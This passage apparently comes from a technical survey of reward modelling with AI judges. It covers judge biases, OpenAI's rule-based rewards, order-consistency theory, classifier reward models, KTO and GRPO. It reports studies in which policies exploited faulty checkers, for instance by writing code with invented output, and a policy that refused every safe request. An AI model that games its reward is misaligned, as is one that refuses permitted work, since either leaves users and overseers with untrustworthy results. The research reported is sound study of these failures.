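Several differences between the two policies could each explain the 60%, so it doesn't show that scores work better than choices. Both policies had the same judge, but one learned from a reward model trained on the judge's A-or-B labels and the other learned from the judge directly. A reward model goes stale during reinforcement learning because it was trained on answers written beforehand, and as the policy changes, its answers look less and less like those. Retraining the reward model along the way would help but takes time. A judge that rates each new answer directly avoids this problem, as well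 as the accuracy lost in copying its preferences into another model. Rating one answer at a time also removes position bias, which was severe for this judge. Comparing the two forms of question alone would require collecting choices and scores on the same material and using both to train the policy in the same way.

### What the comparison leaves untested

The study's main limitation is that Lee and colleagues never trained a reward model on hard versions of the AI's verdicts. They chose soft labels because these convey more information. The human labels were hard, so the main experiment changed both who made the choice and whether the label recorded uncertainty. AI labels might have matched human ones because the verdicts were equally good, or because soft labels made up for worse verdicts.

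The researchers did not measure calibration either. To calculate agreement with people, they converted labels such as 0.6 and 0.4 to 1 and 0. For summaries and helpful dialogue, their judge explained its reasoning before choosing, and Bai and colleagues had found that such reasoning pushes the final probabilities close to 0 or 1. If the same happened here, most labels averaged over the two orders were close to 0, 0.5 or 1, and recorded little more than a loss, a tie or a win. The researchers also did not train a policy on labels from a single order, so the study can't show how much averaging improved the final answers.

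In Google's RLAIF study, sampling 16 explanations for each order of the two responses and averaging the results lowered agreement with people from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. The drop was largest when sampling was most random. Bai and colleagues had found a small improvement from averaging five explanations.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose 90% of the correct labels for some kind of pair favour A. Flipping 20% of the labels at random leaves 74% favouring A and shrinks the best-fitting reward gap from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below one half. A judge that favours longer answers makes mistakes that all favour length, so the reward model learns to reward length.

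Experiments with random errors largely support the first half of this claim. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that flipping 10% of human preference labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Flipping about 16% of labels halved the average reward gap for one model, while a larger model's gap halved at about 33%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports 80.4% accuracy on a standard test after randomising a quarter of the labels, and 75.7% after randomising half.

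Random errors in the labels can produce a systematic error in the reward model. In the flipping experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels flipped. With half of them flipped, the labels contained no information about quality, and the reward model relied on length instead.

*HRLAIF*, a Tencent study by Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), shows how systematic labeling errors can affect a policy. It used ChatGPT as the judge and averaged over both orders of the answers. The judge's labels were 78% accurate on open questions but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, where it tended to reward detail and style over correctness. After training, people preferred the policy's answers more often than before, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 points. Checking final answers against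 known solutions raised label accuracy to at least 80% in both weak categories. After training with those labels and some extra safety data, the satisfactory share rose by 2.08 points instead. The test set had only 240 prompts, so these changes amount to about 11 and 5 prompts, but the pattern is what one would expect if the judge rewarded style over correctness.

Averaging over both answer orders can't remove biases that depend on what an answer contains. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, swapped the order of the answers for all but one of their judges and still found that most judges favoured English answers over those in other languages. Adding judges has limited benefit because different models make some of the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates an average correlation of 0.21 between judges' errors, and 0.34 on the half of the data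 where the judges agreed most.

Human labels can help if developers use them to measure the bias in AI labels. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, argue that mixing a few human labels into a large AI-labelled set doesn't generally correct that bias. Lee and colleagues also saw no gain from combining the two. Xia and colleagues instead take a small set of pairs with both kinds of label, calculate how much the training loss differs between them, and subtract that difference from the loss on the AI-labelled data. In their experiments, this came close to training only on human labels.

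Systematic errors are more dangerous when the verdict is the reward, because the policy can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a common format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", progress stalled. When the word was "python", the models learned to write code with invented output, and their accuracy collapsed. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the damage. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, although it produced fewer errors at the start.

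A judge's accuracy is still a rough guide to whether its labels will improve a policy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, cites work in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The extra-small PaLM 2 improved its policy despite agreeing with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs. But that figure measures agreement with one person's taste, not accuracy against a known answer, and even a perfect judge of summaries would often disagree with an individual annotator.

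## OpenAI's rule-based rewards: many yes-or-no questions in place of one rating

Anthropic and Google each asked the judge one broad question, which of two answers was better. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI replaced it with 21 narrow ones, such as whether an answer contains a short apology. They thought that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" left the judge too much discretion over what counts as harmful. People given loose instructions also rely on their own ideas. When ranking replies to users who had mentioned self-harm, some of OpenAI's annotators favoured those that gave the number of a US hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries.

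The researchers had also observed that language models are more accurate when they classify one specific property than when they rate an answer against a long set of guidelines. They give no measurements, but the claim is plausible. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark built on chats in Brazilian Portuguese, points out that judging one criterion at a time avoids having to combine many qualities into a single overall score. *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand research papers, found that when a judge scored several qualities in one reply, an anomalous score for one could distort the others. Asking about each quality separately reduced the problem.

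### From guidelines to propositions

OpenAI's guidelines for the experiment covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigned each kind of request one of three responses. A request for criminal advice gets a hard refusal, a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who expresses a wish to self-harm gets a soft refusal, which also acknowledges the user's feelings. The model should comply with everything else, including requests that only sound dangerous, such as classifying a hateful text.

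The researchers broke these guidelines down into true-or-false statements about an answer, called propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". A set of rules then ranks combinations of propositions. If the request calls for a hard refusal, the best answers apologise and decline without judging the user. Judgmental refusals rank lower, and answers containing the forbidden material rank last. The same property can count for or against an answer depending on the request. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesirable in a hard one.

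The judge reads the request, the answer and one proposition, along with a few solved examples, and answers only "yes" or "no". The researchers use the probabilities of those two tokens to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true. They chose a judge fine-tuned on helpful conversations, without reinforcement learning, because it identified forbidden content more precisely. It writes no reasoning before its verdict, which avoids the extreme probabilities that Bai and colleagues got from chain of thought.

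Each probability becomes a feature, a number that describes the answer. The researchers added five more features for broader classes such as "ideal". They calculated these by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescaling the results. In total, they used 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests the model should answer.

### From propositions to a reward

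A linear model turns the features into a reward, which is added to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

Here φ₁ to φ_N are the features and w₁ to w_N are their weights. To fit the weights, the researchers needed answers whose ranking they already knew, so they had a model write answers of specified quality. For a request that called for a hard refusal, it wrote one perfect refusal, two refusals with chosen faults and one answer containing the forbidden material. About 6,700 prompts with four answers each supplied all the comparisons they needed, with no human ranking.

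The loss on a pair of answers is

loss = max(0, 1 − (total reward of the better answer − total reward of the worse one)).

The hinge loss falls to zero once the better answer scores at least 1 higher than the worse one, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss with a hard label. Because there are few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough for a low error rate.

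People were needed only to refine the questions put to the judge. The researchers marked which propositions were true of each of 518 answers, then reworded the judge's prompts until its verdicts matched their labels well.

In an invented example with three propositions, a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house. Refusal A is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Refusal B is "What a disgraceful question. I won't help you."

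| | Weight | Refusal A | Refusal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "contains a short apology" | +1.0 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "states inability to comply" | +1.5 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "is judgmental" | −2.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.35 | −0.50 |
| Helpfulness reward | | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Total reward | | 2.55 | 0.10 |

The helpfulness model alone scores B 0.40 higher than A, which would give a loss of 1.40. With the rules added, A scores 2.45 higher than B and the loss is zero.

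The policy trains directly on this total reward. Mu and colleagues did not train another reward model on the judge's verdicts because that extra step can lose some of the guidelines. They had seen this happen with their own human data. The first policy they trained on it refused every safe request in the evaluation, because only a third of the training examples for safe requests included a refusal that annotators had ranked low. A rule-based reward penalises such a refusal as soon as the policy produces one.

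### Why the probabilities need not be calibrated

Constitutional AI used the judge's probability as the training target, whereas OpenAI's method uses the probabilities only as inputs and fits weights to match a known ranking. Fitting the weights can therefore correct some kinds of miscalibration in the probabilities.

Suppose an underconfident judge moves every probability in the example halfway towards 0.5, so that 0.98 becomes 0.74 and 0.05 becomes 0.275. This halves the differences between A and B, so the gap from the rules shrinks from 2.85 to about 1.43. Doubling the weights restores it exactly. Fitting the weights can undo any distortion that shifts all of a proposition's probabilities by the same amount, scales them by the same factor, or does both. It can't recover differences that the judge has lost, for instance by giving 0.99 both to answers that deserve 0.6 and to answers that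 deserve 0.9. It also can't correct a judge that mistakes politeness for an apology.

The probabilities still contain more information than yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a third refusal is as polite as A but adds "you might want to ask yourself why you'd do this", and the judge puts the probability that it is judgmental at 0.40. If the reward used only the verdicts, both refusals would get a "no" and the same reward. With probabilities, the third refusal scores 0.70 lower. Mu and colleagues didn't train a policy on the verdicts alone, so it isn't clear how much these finer differences helped.

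### Accuracy by size of judge

The researchers tried judges of four sizes. The largest was comparable to GPT-4, and the others used roughly 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% as much training compute. The table gives each judge's average accuracy on the propositions, then how often the total reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one after the weights were fitted.

| Judge | Accuracy on propositions | Errors, hard refusals | Errors, soft refusals | Errors, requests to answer |
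|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The extra-small judge did worse than chance on the propositions. Its accuracy on "uses insulting language" was 2%, presumably because it answered yes to nearly everything and few answers were insulting. With fitted weights, it still ranked the ideal hard refusal first about 95% of the time. It can do this because the fit depends on how probabilities differ between answers, even when all of them are on the wrong side of 50%.

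Those error rates probably make the method look better than it is. The test answers came from the same process as the training answers, with deliberate faults added, and the researchers had used their own rules to filter out answers that lacked the intended faults. The answers a policy writes during training are probably harder to tell apart. The accuracy figures may be a little high too, because they come from the same 518 labelled answers that the researchers used to tune the prompts.

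Differences in accuracy between propositions also support asking narrow questions. The large judge was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language. Its worst result, 82.9%, was on whether an answer was complete and accurate, the proposition closest to an overall rating. But judges can also do badly on narrow questions. On whether an answer stated an inability to comply, the small judge was 94.4% accurate and the medium one only 29.1%. A developer who changes the judge therefore has to test every question again.

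A long list of questions also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If it answers 15 questions about a hard refusal with 93.6% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all 15 right only about 37% of the time. A weighted sum tolerates this fairly well, because one wrong verdict usually changes the reward by no more than one weight. A rule that passed an answer only if every verdict was favourable would be much more sensitive to a single error.

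### How the trained policies behaved

OpenAI compared three large policies. One was trained only on helpfulness, one on helpfulness and human safety labels, and one on helpfulness and the rule-based rewards. Members of the research team, who couldn't see which policy wrote each answer, judged the answers to 70 requests that called for a hard refusal and 283 that the model should answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it is high only when both are.

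| Policy | No unsafe content | Doesn't refuse safe requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based policy's lead over the policy trained on human labels is several times its standard error. Its 1.3-point lead over the helpfulness-only policy is about the size of its standard error, so these answers alone don't establish that lead. The difference between the rule-based and helpfulness-only policies is much clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. By the automated measure, 96% of the rule-based policy's answers were free of unsafe content, compared with 69% for the helpfulness-only policy and nearly 100% for the one trained on human labels.

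The human labels may not have been a strong baseline. The first policy trained on them refused everything, so the researchers repaired the data by adding refusals as bad examples for safe requests. The result therefore shows that the rules beat one set of human data on the balance between safety and usefulness, though that data still produced the safest policy.

Further experiments with medium-sized policies show that imitation wasn't enough by itself. After the rule-based policies learned to imitate the ideal synthetic answers, 56% of their hard refusals had the right style. Reinforcement learning with the helpfulness reward alone then reduced that share to zero, while adding the rule-based reward raised it to 77%. Training with human labels reached 94%.

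Weights set by hand did about as well on F1 as fitted ones. The researchers spaced the hand-set weights evenly across the five classes, from −1 for forbidden content to +1 for an ideal answer. F1 was 93.1, compared with 94.1 for the fitted weights, a difference within the noise. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten left F1 almost unchanged but raised the share of refusals in the right style from 3% to 68%. With the smaller weights, the rules had too little influence on the total reward to change how the policy phrased its refusals.

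Larger judges led to fewer refusals of safe requests, while safety stayed about the same. This fits the ranking errors above, which small judges made mostly on requests that the model should answer.

OpenAI has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, according to its paper *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. However, none of the experiments trained a policy on the same judge's ratings of answers against the full guidelines. So they show that a reward built from narrow questions works well, but not how much of its success comes from the questions being narrow.

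### When the judge is asked for a number

A judge can also score one property at a time. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B score how well an answer followed each of 100 safety rules, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were mostly 0, 0.5 or 1.

This was a problem because their method selects the five rules on which two answers differ most, and many rules tie when only three scores are common. So the researchers asked the model whether the answer followed the rule and used the probability of "yes" as the score, which can separate answers that would get the same written score.

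When a rule had nothing to do with the conversation, such as a rule about animal welfare applied to an answer about cybercrime, forcing a yes or no made the probabilities fluctuate for no good reason. Li and colleagues added "irrelevant" as a third option and used the probability of yes minus the probability of no as the score. If the judge gives yes a probability of 0.05, no 0.03 and irrelevant 0.92, the score is 0.02, which is close to neutral. With only yes and no, rescaling the same two numbers to sum to 1 would give yes a probability of 0.63.

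Scores for whole answers cluster too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings bunched near the top of the scale and changed from one run to the next.

Li and colleagues found that using more questions didn't help much. They trained reward models on labels from several sources and tested them on the safety part of RewardBench, which has 740 items. Averaging over all 100 rules gave a score of 93.9, letting GPT-4 choose the better answer gave 93.4, and using the five selected rules gave the highest score, 95.1. The number of questions wasn't the only difference, because Llama applied the rules while GPT-4 made the direct choices, and half a point on 740 items is less than the standard error. The reward model trained with the five rules was more accurate than the one trained on GPT-4's labels on one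 set of questions that a model should refuse (91.2% against 79.4%), but less accurate on harmless questions that sound dangerous (93.2% against 96.0%).

### Do judges see the same things and weigh them differently?

In OpenAI's method, the judge reports what an answer is like, and the weights determine how much each property matters. A single rating combines these two steps. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined in *JudgeProfile* whether judges' overall verdicts can be split in the same way. They asked 21 judges to choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs, and separately to say which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour or factual accuracy. The judges made each attribute comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped, for a total of 182.7 million queries.

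The judges often agreed on the attributes even when they disagreed about the winner. In one pair, 8 of 19 judges preferred the first workout plan and 11 preferred the second, yet all 19 said the second was more specific. Across the dataset, two judges who chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of the attributes counted.

That figure depends heavily on what the researchers counted. They included an attribute only if each judge had given the same verdict in both orders, which left about 22% of the comparisons. The overall choices didn't face this test because the judges made them in only one order. When the researchers used a single order for the attributes too, the advantage disappeared, and agreement was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on winners. When they counted "no clear difference" as a verdict, judges agreed less on attributes than on winners, after adjusting for chance. So judges agree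 on the differences that both find clear, but often disagree about whether there is a clear difference.

Agreement was also weakest on some of the attributes that mattered most. Judges that picked different winners agreed 91.5% of the time on harmfulness, but only 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy, which is difficult to check even when it is the judge's only task.

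There is better evidence that judges weigh attributes differently. Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted each judge's choices from the attribute verdicts. The weights were stable when they refitted the regression on different halves of the data, but varied between judges. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The regression predicted about 82% of choices, but it only describes the judges' behaviour and doesn't show that they add up attributes internally.

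The researchers then replaced each judge's own weights with weights fitted to reference labels, which is close to what OpenAI did with its synthetic rankings. Average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. One dataset made improvement easier because style indicated the right answer, but the gain was still 4.0 points without it. The method used only the judges' verdicts on the attributes, not probabilities.

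The researchers gave four judges a written list of six criteria and compared the results with fitted weights for the same six attributes. The fitted weights were more accurate for three judges and practically equal for the fourth. For Llama 4 Scout, the list raised accuracy from 66.9% to 68.1%, and the weights raised it to 70.7%. A judge given a list still has to weigh the criteria against each other, whereas OpenAI's method uses a linear model to weigh them.

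### Qualities that don't divide into parts

Some judgements may depend on how attributes interact. When two judges agreed on all the attributes counted, and at least 20 were counted, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. This could be due to different weights, qualities missing from the list of 87, or noise. For three of the four judges tested, fine-tuning the judge on all the available labels also beat reweighting, which suggests that adding up separate attributes leaves something out.

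*SESSE* (2026) found no significant difference on RewardBench between capable judges that answered many small questions and the same judges giving one overall verdict after reasoning. The full set of questions took about 282 queries per example instead of one, though capable judges did just as well with far fewer questions. The many-question method did worse on code and reasoning, because small questions about a program or proof can't establish whether the whole program runs or the whole proof holds.

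Splitting a judgment into parts sometimes clearly reduces accuracy. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) had judges decide how well a reference text supported an answer, either as a whole or claim by claim. On partly supported answers, all four judges were 14.5 to 33 points more accurate when they judged the whole answer. One possible reason is that an incomplete answer may contain no false claim for the judge to reject. On another set of questions, all four were at least as accurate when they judged claim by claim.

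Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits behaviour that explicit rules can describe, and that the quality of an essay is much harder to capture with rules. For essays, they suggest using a rule to penalise slang, for example, and a reward model trained on human preferences to judge coherence. Later work has nevertheless used lists of yes-or-no criteria as rewards for many other kinds of task.

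## The order-consistency argument: when a correct ranking is enough

OpenAI's results with its smallest judge showed that a reward can rank answers well even when the judge behind it is often wrong. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. If they are right, a judge that picks the better answer is good enough, even if it estimates its own reliability poorly.

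### What order consistency requires

Write r for an answer's true quality and r̂ for the reward model's score. The reward model is order consistent if, for any two answers of different quality,

(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0.

The product is positive when the two differences have the same sign, so the better answer always gets the higher score. The gaps between scores don't matter, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 50 and 51.

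Nobody observes true quality, so training has to rely on labels. Sun and colleagues assume that a label is more reliable when the answers differ more in quality. If the true gap is Δ, the label is correct with probability ξ(Δ), which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as Δ grows. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where ξ(Δ) = σ(Δ), the logistic function.

Training then aims to produce a reward model whose ranking agrees with the labels as often as possible. The paper confusingly calls this agreement rate a loss, but training should maximise it and minimise the disagreement rate.

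### From agreeing with labels to being right

Sun and colleagues prove that if a reward model agrees closely enough with reliable labels, its ranking must be nearly correct. Suppose the model disagrees with at most a share δε of the labels, where δ is below 1 and ε is below 0.15. Suppose also that the labels are right with probability at least √(1 − 3ε + ε²) + ε, except on a share κ of pairs. Then the model orders at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of the pairs correctly.

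A simpler argument gives a stronger guarantee. The reward model can misorder a pair only if the label is wrong or the model disagrees with the label. The share of misordered pairs is therefore at most the sum of those two rates, which means that

order accuracy ≥ label accuracy − disagreement rate.

If labels are right 99% of the time at every gap and the reward model disagrees with 1% of them, its order accuracy is at least 98%. The paper's formula guarantees only 60%, even with the best choice of δ and ε.

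The argument's main weakness is its premise that δε is below 0.15, which requires the reward model to agree with more than 85% of new labels. If the labels' errors are unpredictable, even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly agrees with a label only when that label is right, so its agreement can't exceed the labels' accuracy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If their errors were independent, their labels were right at most 84% of the time, and no reward model could have met the condition. In the full version of their paper, Sun and colleagues calculate label accuracy for answers whose quality follows a bell curve, and the four examples they list also fall short, ranging from 67.5% to 84.3%.

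### Two judges that are wrong 30% of the time

The guarantee is so weak because it has to cover every possible pattern of errors. Much more is possible when errors are independent. Suppose each label is wrong with probability 30%, whatever the answers contain. A reward model that misorders a share w of the pairs will agree with

0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w = 0.7 − 0.4w

of the labels. A perfect order agrees with 70% of them and every other order agrees with fewer, so maximising agreement still leads to the right order. A reward model that agrees with only 66% of the labels has 90% of the pairs in the right order, although the general guarantee would promise just 36%.

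This works only with enough data. A perfect reward model and one that misorders 10% of pairs differ on only ten of 100 labelled pairs. If each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, there is a 15% chance that the perfect model fails to agree with a majority of those ten labels. On 1,000 pairs the models differ on 100, and the chance falls to about 1 in 45,000. Noisier labels require more data, so telling the two models apart takes about 19 times as many labels at a 45% error rate as at 30%.

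Now suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, which is better in 70% of pairs. This judge is also wrong 30% of the time, but a reward model that scores only length agrees with all of its labels, while one that ranks answers correctly agrees with 70%. Training will favour the model that scores length, and more labels will make that outcome more certain. The general guarantee is exact in this case, because the label accuracy of 70% minus a disagreement rate of zero equals the length-scoring model's accuracy of 70%.

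Both judges score 70%, so their accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Sun and colleagues' assumption doesn't exclude the judge that prefers length either, because their ξ(Δ) is an average over all pairs with the same gap, and a judge that goes by length can still be right more often when the gap is large. The reward model can recover the true order only if the labels favour the better answer more often than not within every group of pairs it can distinguish. The judge that prefers length fails this condition on pairs where the worse answer is longer.

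A reward model that can memorise individual pairs can also learn the judge's mistakes on them, so whether an error behaves as random depends on the reward model as well as the judge.

### Won or lost: an ordinary classifier as a reward model

Training with the Bradley-Terry loss requires pairs of answers and a model built around the difference between two scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a simpler method is enough if only the order of the answers matters. They split each comparison into two examples, labelling the winner 1 and the loser 0. An ordinary classifier then learns to predict the label from the prompt and a single answer. If it gives an answer a probability p of having won, the reward is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when p is above one half.

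The justification is the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of two mistakes is no more than the sum of their separate chances. If the classifier is wrong about 10% of winners and 10% of losers, it makes a mistake on at most 20% of pairs. On the rest, the winner has a positive logit and the loser a negative one, so their order matches the label. The order can be right even when the classifier makes a mistake, for instance if it gives the winner 0.9 and the loser 0.6.

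The paper states this inequality for the rates at which the classifier is right, so the chance of being right about both answers is at most the sum of the two separate chances. This is true but doesn't help, because raising an upper limit on agreement doesn't necessarily raise agreement. An upper limit on errors would be more useful, since lowering it reduces the worst case.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for the losses that developers actually minimise. For any rewards r_w of the winner and r_l of the loser,

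−log σ(r_w − r_l) < −log σ(r_w) − log(1 − σ(r_l)).

The left side is the Bradley-Terry loss and the right side is the classifier's loss on the same two answers, so making the classifier's loss small also makes the Bradley-Terry loss small. But the two losses can differ widely. With rewards of 1 for the winning answer and −1 for the losing one, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.13 and the classifier's is 0.63. With rewards of 3 and 1, the gap between the rewards and the Bradley-Terry loss are the same, but the classifier's loss is 1.36 because it penalises any positive reward for the losing answer. Jung and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the midpoint between the average rewards of good and bad answers from each reward.

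The logit also differs from a Bradley-Terry reward because it reflects an answer's chance of beating a random opponent, which rises with quality as long as all the answers face the same opponents. If half the opponents have a Bradley-Terry reward of 0 and half have 4, answers with rewards of 2, 4 and 6 get logits of 0, 1.05 and 2.74. The logits preserve the order of the rewards but not their equal spacing.

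### Learning from labels that never came in pairs

A classifier that reads one answer at a time can also learn from verdicts on single answers, such as a user's thumbs up or a judge's pass. But these verdicts lack the balance of paired data, where every prompt appears once with a winner and once with a loser, so the prompt alone gives no hint about the label. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well but codes badly. Most of its thumbs-up labels come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down labels from coding prompts, so a classifier can predict the labels well by recognising the subject and ignoring the quality of the answer.

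The correction weights each thumbs-down example by the probability that its prompt came from the thumbs-up data divided by the probability that it came from the thumbs-down data. If 20 coding answers got a thumbs up and 80 got a thumbs down, each thumbs-down example gets a weight of 0.25, so the 80 together count as 20.

Jung and colleagues apply this classifier directly to a policy, following Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains no separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of that answer and the starting model's, and uses this reward in the Bradley-Terry loss. On paired data, the plain classifier loss produced worse policies than DPO, but subtracting the midpoint made them about as good.

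In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) also train policies on separate good and bad labels. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy has made an answer, and z₀ an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. Training maximises σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one, where β controls how quickly the curve flattens.

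Because the curve flattens at both ends, an example has almost no effect once the policy strongly agrees or disagrees with its label. Strong disagreement may mean the label is wrong, so the flattening protects the policy from noise. But it can also make KTO ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. KTO still scored 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair. In another experiment, KTO outperformed DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

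Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested a version of KTO that replaces σ with log σ, which turns the loss into an ordinary classifier loss shifted by z₀. That version scored 42.5% on GSM8K, which suggests that most of KTO's advantage over DPO on this test came from the flattening curve rather than the pairing. They expect DPO to do better when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO otherwise.

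### More than 12,000 runs with simulated labels

Sun and colleagues compared their classifier with Bradley-Terry reward models in more than 12,000 runs. The answers came from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in its original form and after fine-tuning on example answers. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue datasets, each with about 42,000 training prompts.

To know the true order, the researchers treated an existing open reward model's scores as the truth and added errors to its choices. If it scored two answers Δ apart, the simulated label was right with probability σ(βΔ). As β rose from 0.5 to 10, the error rate fell from 38% to 5%. The reward models under test were small and learned from embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a prompt and answer. They were a three-layer neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, a similar network trained to classify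 answers as won or lost, and a classifier made of decision trees.

Each reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and the researchers recorded how highly the "true" reward model scored its picks. The classifiers generally did better, and their results fell less as label errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With the noise held at β = 1, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

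The Bradley-Terry model describes these simulated labels exactly, since σ(βΔ) is its formula with the rewards multiplied by β. A mismatch between the model and the labels therefore can't explain why the classifiers outperformed it. The classifiers may handle noise better in small networks, and the result may not carry over to reward models made by fine-tuning a whole language model.

Most real preference data falls in the range where the classifiers won. If InstructGPT's labels were at most 84% accurate, at least 16% were wrong. But the simulated errors depended only on the gap in quality, not on length, style or position. The experiments therefore tested noise that averages out, and don't show how either method handles a language model's consistent biases.

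The researchers also tried comparing answers to different prompts. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often similar in quality, which makes the label less reliable. Pairing answers across prompts widened the average quality gap and produced better reward models. The benefit was largest when the same-prompt pairs were chosen to be similar, and it mostly disappeared when they were the best and worst of ten answers. A reward model can easily score a recipe against a legal explanation, but a person or a language model may find this much harder, so the simulation probably overstates the practical gain.

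### Choosing an answer or training a policy

Sun and colleagues evaluated every reward model by using it to pick the highest-scoring of 500 answers, partly because training a policy for each run would have taken too much compute. This choice favours their argument because the pick depends only on the order of the scores, so any two reward models that rank the answers the same way pick the same one.

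Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model is different. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y, r(y) is the reward and τ is the weight of the penalty, then

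π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ).

In this example, a prompt has three answers, the starting model assigns them equal probability, and τ is 1. The four sets of rewards below rank the answers in the same order but lead to very different policies.

| Rewards | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 30.1% | 33.2% | 36.7% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
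| 0, 1, 10 | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98% |
| 0, 9, 10 | under 0.01% | 26.9% | 73.1% |

Changing τ can correct the overall scale, but not uneven spacing like that in the last two rows. Dividing τ by ten, for example, makes the first row identical to the second. The penalty is there because rewards are sometimes wrong, and a wrong reward of 10 puts nearly all the probability on a bad answer. If the order were certainly right, a developer might be happy with 99.98% on the best answer.

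Ranking the rewards correctly doesn't even guarantee that the better answer becomes the more likely one. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this for DPO with contradictory labels. Suppose 60% of labels favour A over B, but the starting model writes A only 20% of the time and B 80%. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy under DPO writes A 27% of the time. Training has made A more likely, but the reward gap of 0.41 is too small to offset the starting model's 4-to-1 odds in favour of B. With a weight of 0.1, the best policy would write A 94% of the time.

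GRPO removes the scale of the rewards by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but the spacing between rewards still affects the update, even when their order stays the same. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the middle answer gets an adjusted reward of zero. With 0, 1 and 10, it gets −0.59, so training makes it less likely. With 0, 9 and 10, it gets +0.59, so training makes it more likely.

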